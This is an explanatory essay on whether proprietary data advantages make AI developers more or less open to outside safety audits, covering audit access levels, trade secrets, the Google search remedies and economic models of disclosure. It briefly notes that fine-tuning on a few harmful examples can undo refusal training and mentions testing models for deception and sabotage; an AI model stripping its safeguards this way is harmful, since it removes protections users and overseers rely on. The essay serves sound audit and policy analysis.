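# Proprietary data advantages and their effect on external safety scrutiny

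## What is a data advantage, and what counts as external scrutiny?

A data advantage, which business writers often call a data moat, is a lead over rivals that rests on data they cannot get or easily replace. External scrutiny is the examination of an AI system's safety by people the developer does not employ, such as auditors, government testers, academics or competitors. A data advantage could make a company more or less willing to let outsiders examine its systems. No study seems to have measured this effect directly, and most of the indirect evidence fits more than one explanation.

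In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a long public document about the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company worked with Gray Swan, an outside firm that builds automated attacks on AI systems, to test the model's resistance to such attacks. The card describes the training data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.6 at least named the broad sources: the public internet, partner organisations, and the company's users, trainers and researchers.

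OpenAI has published a somewhat fuller account of Astra's data because the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a training-data summary, which describes the sources and kinds of data without releasing the data themselves. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the top size band for every medium, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It confirms that OpenAI obtained private datasets from third parties but names none of them. In the field for the most relevant internet domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

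A company can let outsiders attack its model and still decline to say much about what went into it. That alone does not prove that fear of competitors is the reason.

### Four kinds of exclusive data

Training data are the obvious example of a data advantage. OpenAI gets some of its training data through partnerships that give it archives and metadata the public cannot see. It also commissions data, and had experienced professionals create examples of real office work so that the model would get better at such tasks. A rival with enough money could perhaps commission similar data, so this is a weaker advantage than an archive with a single owner.

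Records of user interaction are harder to buy. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings. A newcomer without users has no such records.

Companies also accumulate records of what their models do in use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and counted how often its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as its predecessor. The result matters for safety, but nobody without those tasks can repeat the count.

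Private test sets are the last kind. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks contain conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, built around situations that its existing models handled badly. Even a developer without competitors has a good reason to keep a test private, because contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, inflates the model's score. But when the test is private, outsiders have to take the score on trust.

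These categories overlap, since one conversation can serve as a training example and later as the basis for a test question. A large volume of data is an advantage only if the data suit the task and rivals lack a substitute. Manne and Auer (2024) pointed out in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon held vast stores of data but by early 2024 had failed to outcompete the start-ups OpenAI and Midjourney in generative AI. Their observation describes one moment in a fast-moving market, but it gives reason to doubt that whoever has the most data leads.

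A company can also lead for reasons other than data. A design advantage comes from a model's architecture, which is the structure of its network. Research know-how is unpublished knowledge of training methods, experimental results and the pace of progress. Know-how and data are also hard to separate cleanly. A method for filtering a public web archive is know-how, but the filtered collection it produces is data.

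### Four kinds of scrutiny

People use the word "audit" loosely, so Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, separate the activities it can cover. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit, in their usage, is a qualified party's systematic check of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims against the facts or a standard. They want audits of the most capable systems to rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that measure, they found that proper audits of leading AI developers did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage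 by its models as an early example at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

In a shared evaluation, a company lets outsiders run safety tests on its model, or exchanges tests and results with them, without opening the whole organisation to inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems in this way. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

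Publication means that a company releases system cards, research papers or training-data summaries that anyone can read, including rivals. With researcher access to data, the company lets outside academics work with the records themselves, so they can ask questions the company did not think of or would rather not ask. A company may offer a lot of one form of scrutiny and little of another, and a single score for "openness" would hide that difference.

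### What each level of access lets an auditor find

How much an outside reviewer can find depends on what the company lets them see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels, using terms mostly from software testing.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Run test sets; search for inputs that make the system fail |
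| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word the model picks | Use those clues to guide the search |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to train it further | Calculate damaging inputs, study the model's internal workings, bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, details of deployment, results of internal tests | Trace problems to data or methods; judge the developer's precautions; aim new tests at the gaps |

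An auditor with black-box access can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can rule out other failures without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. To test whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal, a black-box auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity reflects the user's politics. If a classifier (a simple program that sorts cases into groups) cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones by that activity, the auditor has much stronger evidence that this form of pandering will not occur.

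White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which means giving it a short round of extra training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but several research groups have almost entirely undone that training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. Auditors can use the same method to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Yet white-box access does not include the training data, even if it lets an auditor examine every number in a company's network. Examining the data requires outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They add that access to data helps an auditor look for poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples for a model to learn from, detect contamination, and judge whether a developer used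 copyrighted work lawfully. The same audit therefore poses different risks to a firm with a design advantage and a firm with a data advantage.

Documents and staff interviews can show auditors things that the model and its data can't, such as whether commercial deadlines put pressure on a safety team to narrow its work or sign off early. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview employees.

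Not everyone thinks auditors need so much access. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, dismisses the argument of Casper and colleagues as the result of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access, and produces results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The disagreement shrinks once the auditor's question is clear, because auditors can use outputs to establish whether a system treated two groups of test cases differently, but outputs are a poor guide to why it did so or what it learned from.

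Companies have a stake in this argument because limiting auditors to black-box access keeps a company's data, design and most of its know-how hidden from them. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

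### How a trade secret arises and ends

Companies that decline to disclose such things often invoke trade secrets. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives three conditions that most countries apply. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible in the relevant industry. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Its holder must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements. Protection requires no application or registration, and it lasts as long as the information meets the conditions. Knowledge of what did not work can also qualify, because it would let a competitor skip the attempt, and much research know-how is of this kind.

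The definition of a trade secret in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) includes compilations, formulas, designs, methods and processes, so it can cover a dataset as well as an architecture or a training recipe. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, an article for the legal trade, lists data pipelines, training protocols, model weights and architectures together as assets suited to protection. The legal definition is therefore unlikely to explain any difference in behavior between firms with a data advantage and firms with a design advantage.

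A trade secret is also more fragile than a patent. The American statute allows competitors to discover the secret independently or by taking a product apart to learn how it was made. Protection ends for everyone if such a competitor or the holder publishes the information, or if it loses its commercial value. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that once a secret is public, "anyone may have access to it and use it at will".

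A company can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection. The agreement itself counts as one of the reasonable steps that maintain that protection. Trade secrecy is therefore a serious reason to refuse publication, but a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential audit. Some risk remains, because suing an auditor who leaks the information cannot make it secret again. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk, since rival developers regularly try to hire them.

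### Auditors, the public and the law

A company may therefore be willing to show an auditor information that it will not show the public. Farley and Lansang (2025) describe in *AI Auditing* how the hiring-software firm HireVue engaged an outside auditor, ORCAA, to examine one of its products for assessing job candidates. ORCAA concluded that HireVue met the legal bar for nondiscrimination, but it had not evaluated the models more likely to produce biased results or analysed any of the data behind the recommendations. When critics said this narrow scope made the audit misleading, ORCAA could not use its full findings to reply because a nondisclosure agreement covered them.

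Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise similar to those used in other industries. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a version with the sensitive parts redacted. The usefulness of a redacted version depends on who decides what to remove.

A disclosure required by law is little evidence of a company's willingness to be open. OpenAI's training-data summary shows what the EU demands, and it reflects the company's own inclinations mainly where the form left it a choice, as when OpenAI described types of website without naming any. A government can also require a company to hand over data and still owe it confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticides, the US Supreme Court considered safety data that companies had given to a regulator to get their products approved.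 According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*, the Court held that where the statute had let companies mark such data as trade secrets, the regulator would violate their property rights by disclosing the data without authority.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for what a firm loses when rivals learn something it has disclosed. Avoiding this loss would link a firm's secrecy to its data advantage, but the firm could also keep quiet for other reasons. It may want to protect the personal details in users' conversations, even where no rival could profit from them. It may fear legal liability, since a full list of training sources could give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. It may also have security concerns, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how their models might help someone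 build chemical or biological weapons. Expense may deter it too, as deep audits take time and money that a less careful competitor saves. Finally, an audit might embarrass the firm by exposing weak performance or careless risk management, which it would want to hide whether or not its data were special.

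## How does an advantage built on data differ from one built on model design?

Data and model designs are both nonrival, meaning that many firms can use them at the same time without using them up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give location histories, medical records and driving data as examples. If a hospital lets ten companies train on its scans, each of them has the full set. Jones and Tonetti conclude that society may gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. A firm that holds the data may still hoard them, because a newcomer could use the same records to displace it. Jones and Tonetti suggest giving consumers the property rights to the data, since consumers would weigh their privacy against the money they could make by selling broadly.

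Disclosure gives away more of an advantage built on model design than of one built on data. A competent team can build an architecture from its description in a research paper, but a description of a dataset doesn't include the records themselves, which may number in the billions.

Firms can also make data scarce by contract. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which proposes a method for valuing company data, treats data under an exclusive licence as a rival good and adds that a non-exclusive licence may lose value each time the owner grants another one. Data also become outdated. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), adding older observations can make predictions worse as the world changes. A firm whose lead depends on data about a changing world therefore needs a steady supply of new records as well as a large archive.

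### How firms learn from their users

Data advantages are usually described as a loop in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two kinds of learning that this description treats as one. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from all its customers, as when a search engine uses millions of clicks to decide which page to rank first. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one customer through repeated use, as when a writing assistant picks up someone's preferred style.

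Data pooled across customers make the product equally more attractive to new and existing customers. Data about one customer mostly give that customer a reason to stay, because a rival would have to start with no history. In the model, the size of the firm's advantage depends on how much data it has already gathered and on the shape of its learning curve, meaning how fast the product improves as data accumulate.

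Hagiu and Wright are sceptical of the stronger versions of the loop, and argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for managers, that people usually overestimate the advantage that data confer. Their policy article *Data-enabled learning* explains that learning from data does not always create a network effect (a product becoming more valuable as more people use it), and that when it does, the effect is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect. For example, a spell-checker that already catches nearly every mistake gains little from another million users, whereas a telephone network keeps gaining value as people join.

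### Diminishing returns and a worked example

The value of extra data can be uneven. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), some of whom worked at Amazon, studied the company's sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, but with diminishing returns. Adding more products to the dataset mostly did not help. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied changes in how long search engines kept their logs. They found little evidence that shorter retention made results less accurate, which fits the point about stale data.

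A simple formula can show what diminishing returns mean for a rival. Suppose a model's error rate is

error = a · n^(−b)

where n is the number of useful records, b sets how quickly errors fall as n grows, and a captures everything else, including the model's design and the developer's know-how. Take b = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration. Ten times the data then divides the error rate by 10^0.3, which is almost exactly 2. If a firm makes errors in 10% of cases with one million records, it makes errors in about 5% with ten million and about 2.5% with a hundred million. The second tenfold increase requires ninety million new records, against nine million for the first, and removes half as many errors.

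A rival that uses the same methods with a tenth of the data makes twice as many errors. The gap is smaller if errors fall more slowly as data grows (a smaller b), or if the rival can buy substitute data. For example, suppose the leader has 100 million records and the rival has 10 million. If the rival buys 80 million more, each half as useful as one of the leader's, it has the equivalent of 50 million.

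| Value of b | Extra errors with a tenth of the leader's data | Extra errors after buying substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 216% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 7% |

Some cases may also be impossible to get right with any amount of data. If 5% of cases are like that, the leader's total error rate in the example is 7.5% and the rival's is 10% before it buys anything. The rival now makes a third more errors than the leader, a difference customers may not notice.

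The formula probably makes small rivals look stronger than they are in one respect. *Data for Inclusion* (2025), citing work by the economists Farboodi and Veldkamp, points out that returns can increase in the early stages of collecting data. A newcomer with very few records may be stuck at this stage because its product is too poor to attract the users who would improve it.

If a model's error is a × n^(−b), where n is the number of records, a better design lowers a. With b = 0.3, a method that halves a reduces error as much as having ten times the data. A newcomer with such a method could therefore match a firm that has ten times its records, until the larger firm adopts the same method.

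### The Google search case

The American antitrust case against Google examined in unusual detail how data can be a barrier to competition. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive agreements that made it the default on phones and browsers. Judge Mehta decided the remedies in September, in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025).

Much of the court's reasoning concerns scale, by which it means the volume of queries and the user data that come with them. Users entered nine times more queries on Google than on all its rivals combined, and nineteen times more on mobile devices. Google also received a much wider range of queries. In a seven-day sample of 3.7 million different phrases searched on Google or Microsoft's Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

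Breadth matters because rare queries are the difficult ones. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem" in which a new company with enough money can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the remaining 20% require obscure and specific sources. Mehta accepted that returns diminish and used this as an argument for sharing Google's data, because smaller search engines would improve faster and faster with it until extra data stopped helping much. Google's own lead in quality did not come from data volume alone. Its RankEmbed ranking models contributed directly to that lead, though Google trained them on a small fraction of its traffic.

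Mehta attributed Google's position only partly to data. He also credited its engineers, steady innovation and business decisions. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser partly because lawful conduct had also helped it keep its monopoly.

Google must give approved competitors two kinds of data:

- A single snapshot of information about its web index. For each page this includes an identifier and web address, the dates when Google first saw it and last visited it, and a spam score. Google does not have to hand over the content of the pages, so a competitor still has to collect that itself.
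- Records of how users interact with search results, at least twice. These include the data behind Glue, a huge log that links queries and results to clicks and other actions, and the click-and-query data that Google used to train RankEmbed.

Google may keep its algorithms, its ranking signals, the scores that human raters gave to web pages, and its advertising data. It may also keep the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things, because Google did not derive it directly from user data. The judge made Google share part of its data advantage because the company had gained its user data partly through illegal contracts, but he protected most of its engineering.

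Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, argued that a firm has less reason to innovate if it must share the results with competitors. The government's expert, Dr Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. Judge Mehta took Murphy's concern seriously and reduced the risk by narrowing the data Google had to share, but he thought that competition from AI companies would keep Google investing. Hagiu and Wright similarly warn in their policy article that mandatory sharing can end up hurting customers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, argued, by contrast, that Mehta had cut back the data-sharing proposals so far that they might not work.

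The companies that receive the data must accept scrutiny too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment that December, says that they must meet security standards, agree to regular security and privacy audits, pose no risk to national security, show that they plan to compete, and requalify every year. AI companies are eligible, and the opinion names OpenAI among the established competitors that should have no trouble requalifying.

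Both sides have appealed. In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing, arguing that it could not recover exposed trade secrets if it later won (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused in May, but only because sharing was still months away. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again (MLex, 2026). Enforcers have asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The appeals were undecided at the start of December 2026, and the two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

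The European Union has gone further, ordering Google to give rival search engines and AI chatbots daily search records for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). Daily records are worth more than an occasional copy because search data go stale. Google had tried to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the shared data. Unusual queries can identify the people who typed them, but they are also where Google's advantage over its rivals is greatest, so Google may have been trying to protect privacy, its business, or both. In September Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*.

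The European order also shows that a company can be required to share data without facing much scrutiny. Companies that license the data from January 2027 must pass external audits, but according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026), no outside auditor will check the figures Google reports about its costs and its filtering of the data.

### Do data advantages last in AI?

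Investors make some of the boldest claims that the two kinds of advantage differ. *Fruits of the Walled Garden* (Andrusko and Rampell, 2025) was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes money when the start-ups it backs succeed. It argues that start-ups can't compete with the big AI developers on model size, computing power or distribution, but can collect exclusive data that are "nearly impossible to replicate".

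Andrusko and Rampell give two examples. vLex, a legal software company that began in Spain in 2000, spent years acquiring, licensing and digitising court decisions and statutes scattered across regional jurisdictions. OpenEvidence licensed medical research, much of it behind publishers' paywalls, for an AI system that answers doctors' questions. Andrusko and Rampell offer no measurements comparing either product with one that lacks the data. The material in their examples also came originally from courts and publishers, so a rival could collect the same judgments, or sign its own agreement with a publisher unless the first company's licence is exclusive. In such cases, the advantage comes from the contract terms and the years of work.

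User feedback is harder for a rival to buy, but the Google case gives reason to doubt that it determines who leads in AI. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT handled about 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million. Mehta nevertheless found that AI companies were constantly competing for the lead in quality. He also found no evidence that Google's vast search data made Gemini's answers better than those of other chatbots, so he did not order Google to share Gemini's training data. Google had considered training its basic Gemini models on records of queries and clicks, but decided that the benefits didn't justify it. An enormous data advantage in one product may therefore give a company little advantage in a related one.

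Public collections of text have also become very large. In 2024 Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released FineWeb, a filtered collection of about 15 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, and described how they built it in *The FineWeb Datasets*. FineWeb would fall in the top size band, which is the band OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra's text. A rival can get ordinary web text without anyone's private archive, but it may still lack the specialised material that a leading developer has licensed or commissioned.

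A second substitute is synthetic data, meaning examples that one model generates to train another. Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained a small programming model on carefully filtered code and on textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It outperformed many much larger models on a standard coding test. Synthetic data suits programming and mathematics especially well because a computer can check many of the answers and discard the bad ones. The paper's method also depended on access to another company's model, which makes it a form of distillation that the company could try to forbid or block.

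Synthetic data are a poor substitute for records of real events. A plausible patient record generated by a model isn't evidence of how a real patient responded to a drug. The same applies to records of how an AI system behaves in use, such as those from OpenAI's internal Codex tasks. Such records seem likely to stay exclusive longer than general training text, and they are among the data outside safety researchers would most like to see.

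### What a rival gains from each disclosure

Whether a disclosure harms a firm depends on what a rival could do with the information.

| What the firm discloses | What a rival gains | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture | A design it can copy at once | The training data, and the know-how to train the model well |
| Training methods and failed experiments | Better results from its own data, and fewer wasted attempts | The firm's data |
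| A description of a dataset | Pointers to sources, and perhaps hints about how to filter and mix them | The records and the right to use them |
| The dataset itself | The records behind the data advantage | New records, if the data go stale |
| A test score | A target to beat | Nearly everything needed to reach it |

The transformer is a clear example of a published architecture that rivals copied. Google described this type of neural network in a 2017 paper, and Mehta notes that modern language models, including those of Google's competitors, are now built on it.

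How much a description of a dataset helps competitors depends on its detail. A competitor learns very little from "licensed medical journals". If it knows the publisher's name, it can seek a licence of its own or, if the existing licence is exclusive, approach the publisher when that licence expires. A list of the exact proportions of each source, with the rules for filtering them, also reveals know-how about building the dataset. This gives a firm a competitive reason to describe its sources in broad categories, as OpenAI did in its EU summary, though fear of copyright claims would lead to the same choice.

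We can apply the earlier formula, with b still at 0.3, to two firms. One has ten times as much data as its rival, and the other has the same amount as its rival. Each invents a method that halves its errors.

- The firm with more data made half as many errors as its rival before the invention and makes a quarter as many after it. If it publishes the method, the rival's errors halve too, and the firm is back to making half as many.
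- The firm with no data advantage makes half as many errors as its rival while the method is secret. If it publishes, the two are equal.

A firm that leads because of its model design loses that lead if it publishes its methods. A firm that leads because it has more data also gives something up by publishing its methods, but it keeps the part of its lead that comes from the data. It would lose that part if it released the data instead. Publishing a test score would do either firm very little harm, unless the result was embarrassing.

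Firms with a data advantage can publish their methods and let outsiders test their models without giving up that advantage, but they will probably guard their data. Firms with a design advantage will probably be more willing to describe their data and more secretive about how they build and train their models. Both are likely to protect their models' weights, because a rival that obtained them could use the finished model without needing the data or the design.

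If the prediction is right, a firm with a data advantage could publish a great deal and still refuse to let auditors examine its training data. The prediction is weaker for confidential audits than for publication, because rivals gain only if the auditor leaks the data.

Google's own history is a serious objection to this prediction. In 2017 Google had an enormous data advantage in search, and it published the transformer, as the prediction would suggest. Other companies used the design to build chatbots, which people now use for some of the questions they once typed into a search engine. By its own calculation, OpenAI had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Google kept its search data, but the published method helped create a kind of product for which those data mattered much less.

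Publishing a method can reduce the value of a firm's data, because the method may make the data less useful or let rivals manage with data they already have. The formula leaves out this effect. A firm that foresees it has a reason to keep its methods secret too, however much data it holds. The prediction should therefore hold best for firms that expect their data to stay valuable whatever methods rivals adopt, such as a company with exclusive medical records. It should hold less well for general AI developers, which usually have some exclusive data and a lot of unpublished know-how, and can't be sure which keeps them ahead.

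## What do theory and company records predict about firms with secrets?

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled when a firm will volunteer information that its rivals could use. Their models deal with disclosure to investors and customers, not safety auditors, but they show how having a secret can lead an honest firm to withhold information and how a confidential audit might lead it to disclose. Accounting researchers later tested the main prediction on company filings, often by comparing American states whose courts strengthened trade-secret protection with states whose courts did not.

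### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose a firm knows how good its product is, buyers do not, and the firm can prove its quality at no cost. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such a firm will always disclose its quality, even if no law requires it. Dranove and Jin (2010) describe the process, which economists call unravelling, in their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The best firm discloses to set itself apart. Buyers then expect lower quality from the firms that stay silent, so the second-best firm has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm is left.

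Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grades range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, an employer will guess that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing. Once they do, the guess falls to 2.45, and more students want to reveal. The process cannot stop halfway, because the best student in a silent group always has a higher grade than the group's average.

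We can't safely assume that an AI company that withholds its safety results has terrible ones, as this argument would imply. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument, several of them strong, and point to markets where it fails. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing. Restaurants usually didn't show customers their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to.

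### What a secret changes

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost to the argument, a fixed amount c that a firm loses if it discloses. His *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) sets out a later version in which the secret concerns future demand for the firm's product. A simpler example gives the same kind of result.

Let quality range evenly from 0 to 1, and let the audience value each firm at its best estimate of that firm's quality. A firm that discloses quality x ends up with x − c. If all firms below some threshold x stay silent, the audience values each of them at the group's average, which is x/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

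x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and 60% of firms stay silent. The audience values a silent firm at 0.3. A firm with a quality of 0.5 would end up with only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it disclosed, so it stays silent even though it is better than the audience thinks.

Silence is therefore much weaker evidence against a firm that has something valuable to protect. Bad firms benefit from this because the audience can't distinguish them from decent firms with secrets. A firm with a quality of 0.1 is also valued at 0.3, so it has a strong reason to claim that it has valuable secrets too.

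The disclosure cost, c, depends on what the firm must reveal to prove its claim. For a company with a data advantage, c is low for publishing a test score but high for proving that the test questions weren't in the training data, if the proof requires revealing that data. The model therefore predicts that such a company will stay silent mainly on questions it can answer only by revealing its data.

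A large data advantage might also increase the pressure to disclose, because it leaves outsiders more uncertain about what the firm has. If quality in the example ranges from 0 to b instead of from 0 to 1, the share of silent firms is 2c/b. Doubling the range halves that share, but doubling the disclosure cost as well restores it. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies firms for which uncertainty and disclosure costs rise together, which seems a fair description of a company with a big private dataset. The effect of uncertainty alone is also disputed. In Verrecchia's 2001 version, a bigger gap between what the manager and the market know generally leads to more disclosure, but he acknowledges that other reasonable models predict the opposite.

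The term c can also represent losses unrelated to rivals. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. That definition covers both the risk of a copyright lawsuit and the loss of a lead over rivals, so we cannot tell from a company's silence which it fears.

### What a confidential audit changes

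If the firm can hire an auditor who examines everything in private and publishes only the firm's quality, rivals learn nothing else. The firm's only costs are then the fee and its staff's time, say 0.05. The threshold falls to 0.1, and only 10% of firms stay silent.

| Cost of proving quality | Firms that stay silent | Audience's estimate of a silent firm | Average cost across all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
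| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 | 0 |

When proof costs 0.3, the audience values a silent firm at 0.3. When the audit lets firms buy proof for 0.05, that value falls to 0.05, because protecting a secret no longer explains much about why a firm stays silent.

Some firms would lose if proof became cheaper. If its cost falls from 0.3 to 0.05, firms with a quality below 0.35 are worse off, since they used to be valued at 0.3 for saying nothing, while firms above 0.35 gain. If proof had previously cost 0.5 or more, every firm would have stayed silent and been valued at 0.5, and the average firm would lose from the arrival of a cheap audit. This is because disclosure only moves value from worse firms to better ones, and audits cost money. Smith points out that a firm in these models would rather commit in advance never to disclose.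 A company might therefore oppose an audit scheme before it knows its own results but still sign up once it has good ones.

The 10% figure rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on what quality is and wants more of it.
- The firm knows its own quality and cares what the audience thinks of it now.
- The audience knows the cost of disclosure and draws the right conclusion from silence.
- The auditor measures quality correctly, keeps the secrets, and has the audience's trust.

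The most important assumption here is that the auditor does not leak secrets. If there is a 10% chance that the auditor leaks a secret worth 0.3, the expected cost of an audit rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and 16% of firms stay silent. Technical methods that let outsiders check data without seeing them could reduce this risk.

Distrust does more damage. Imagine an audience that only half believes auditors, and moves halfway from its estimate of a silent firm towards the audited figure. The threshold firm then gains half of x/2 from an audit that costs 0.05, which makes the threshold 0.2. If the audience moved only a tenth of the way, the threshold would be 1 and no firm would bother. (This is a rough rule of thumb. A perfectly rational audience would also work out how often auditors err, and in which direction.)

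Dranove and Jin give several reasons to distrust certifiers. Bond issuers choose and pay the agency that rates them, so a generous agency may win more business. A garage that tests car emissions can attract customers by gaining a reputation for easy passes. Even honest certifiers' ratings can mislead if the seller gets several and publishes only the most flattering one.

Certifiers' concern for their reputations may not solve this, because it can lead them to provide less information (Bouvard and Levy, 2018). In Bouvard and Levy's model, competition between certifiers helps when a seller can use only one of them but makes the problem worse when a seller can collect several certificates. AI developers often use several outside evaluators for one model, so adding evaluators may not make the results more trustworthy if the developer decides who tests what. An audience may also mistake a narrow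 audit, such as HireVue's, for a verdict on the whole company.

### Does the firm know the answer?

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can fail even if disclosure costs nothing, because outsiders may not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. A firm that has no results, and cannot prove that it has none, looks the same as a firm hiding bad ones.

Keep quality between 0 and 1, and let p be the chance that a firm has no test results. The audience then values a silent firm at a weighted average of two groups, the firms without results, whose average quality is 1/2, and the firms hiding results below the threshold x, whose average is x/2. The threshold is the point at which disclosure brings a firm exactly that value:

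x = [p · ½ + (1 − p) · x · (x/2)] / [p + (1 − p) · x]

The threshold is x = √p / (1 + √p), where p is the share of firms with no results. If a quarter of firms have no results, the threshold is one third, so a third of the firms with results stay silent. These make up another quarter of all firms. In total, half of all firms say nothing, and half of those have no results to disclose.

This seems to describe many safety questions realistically. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested for a particular danger. Exclusive data make this worse, because outsiders can't repeat tests built on a company's private records and may never hear of them. The company could then withhold a bad result without raising suspicion, even if the result would be of no use to a rival.

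A regulator could remove this cover by making companies state which tests they have run. Making them publish every result is riskier. Dranove and Jin report the argument, from work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell, that firms may respond to such a rule by testing less. For example, a drug company that must disclose all its findings on side effects might run fewer studies of side effects.

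### When bad news keeps rivals out

A fixed cost represents competition crudely, because some news helps rivals much more than other news. Smith separates news about one firm from news about a market that several firms could serve. A firm is glad to announce that it has cut its own costs, because competitors may pull back in response. But announcing strong demand for a product that anyone could make will attract competitors.

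In a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, an established firm faces one possible entrant. If the entrant is likely to enter anyway, because entry is cheap or the market already looks promising, the firm has little reason to keep secrets and discloses everything to impress its investors. If the entrant is undecided, the firm's disclosure could determine whether it enters, so the firm may withhold some or all of what it knows. Good news could attract the entrant, while bad news may be worth revealing because it discourages entry.

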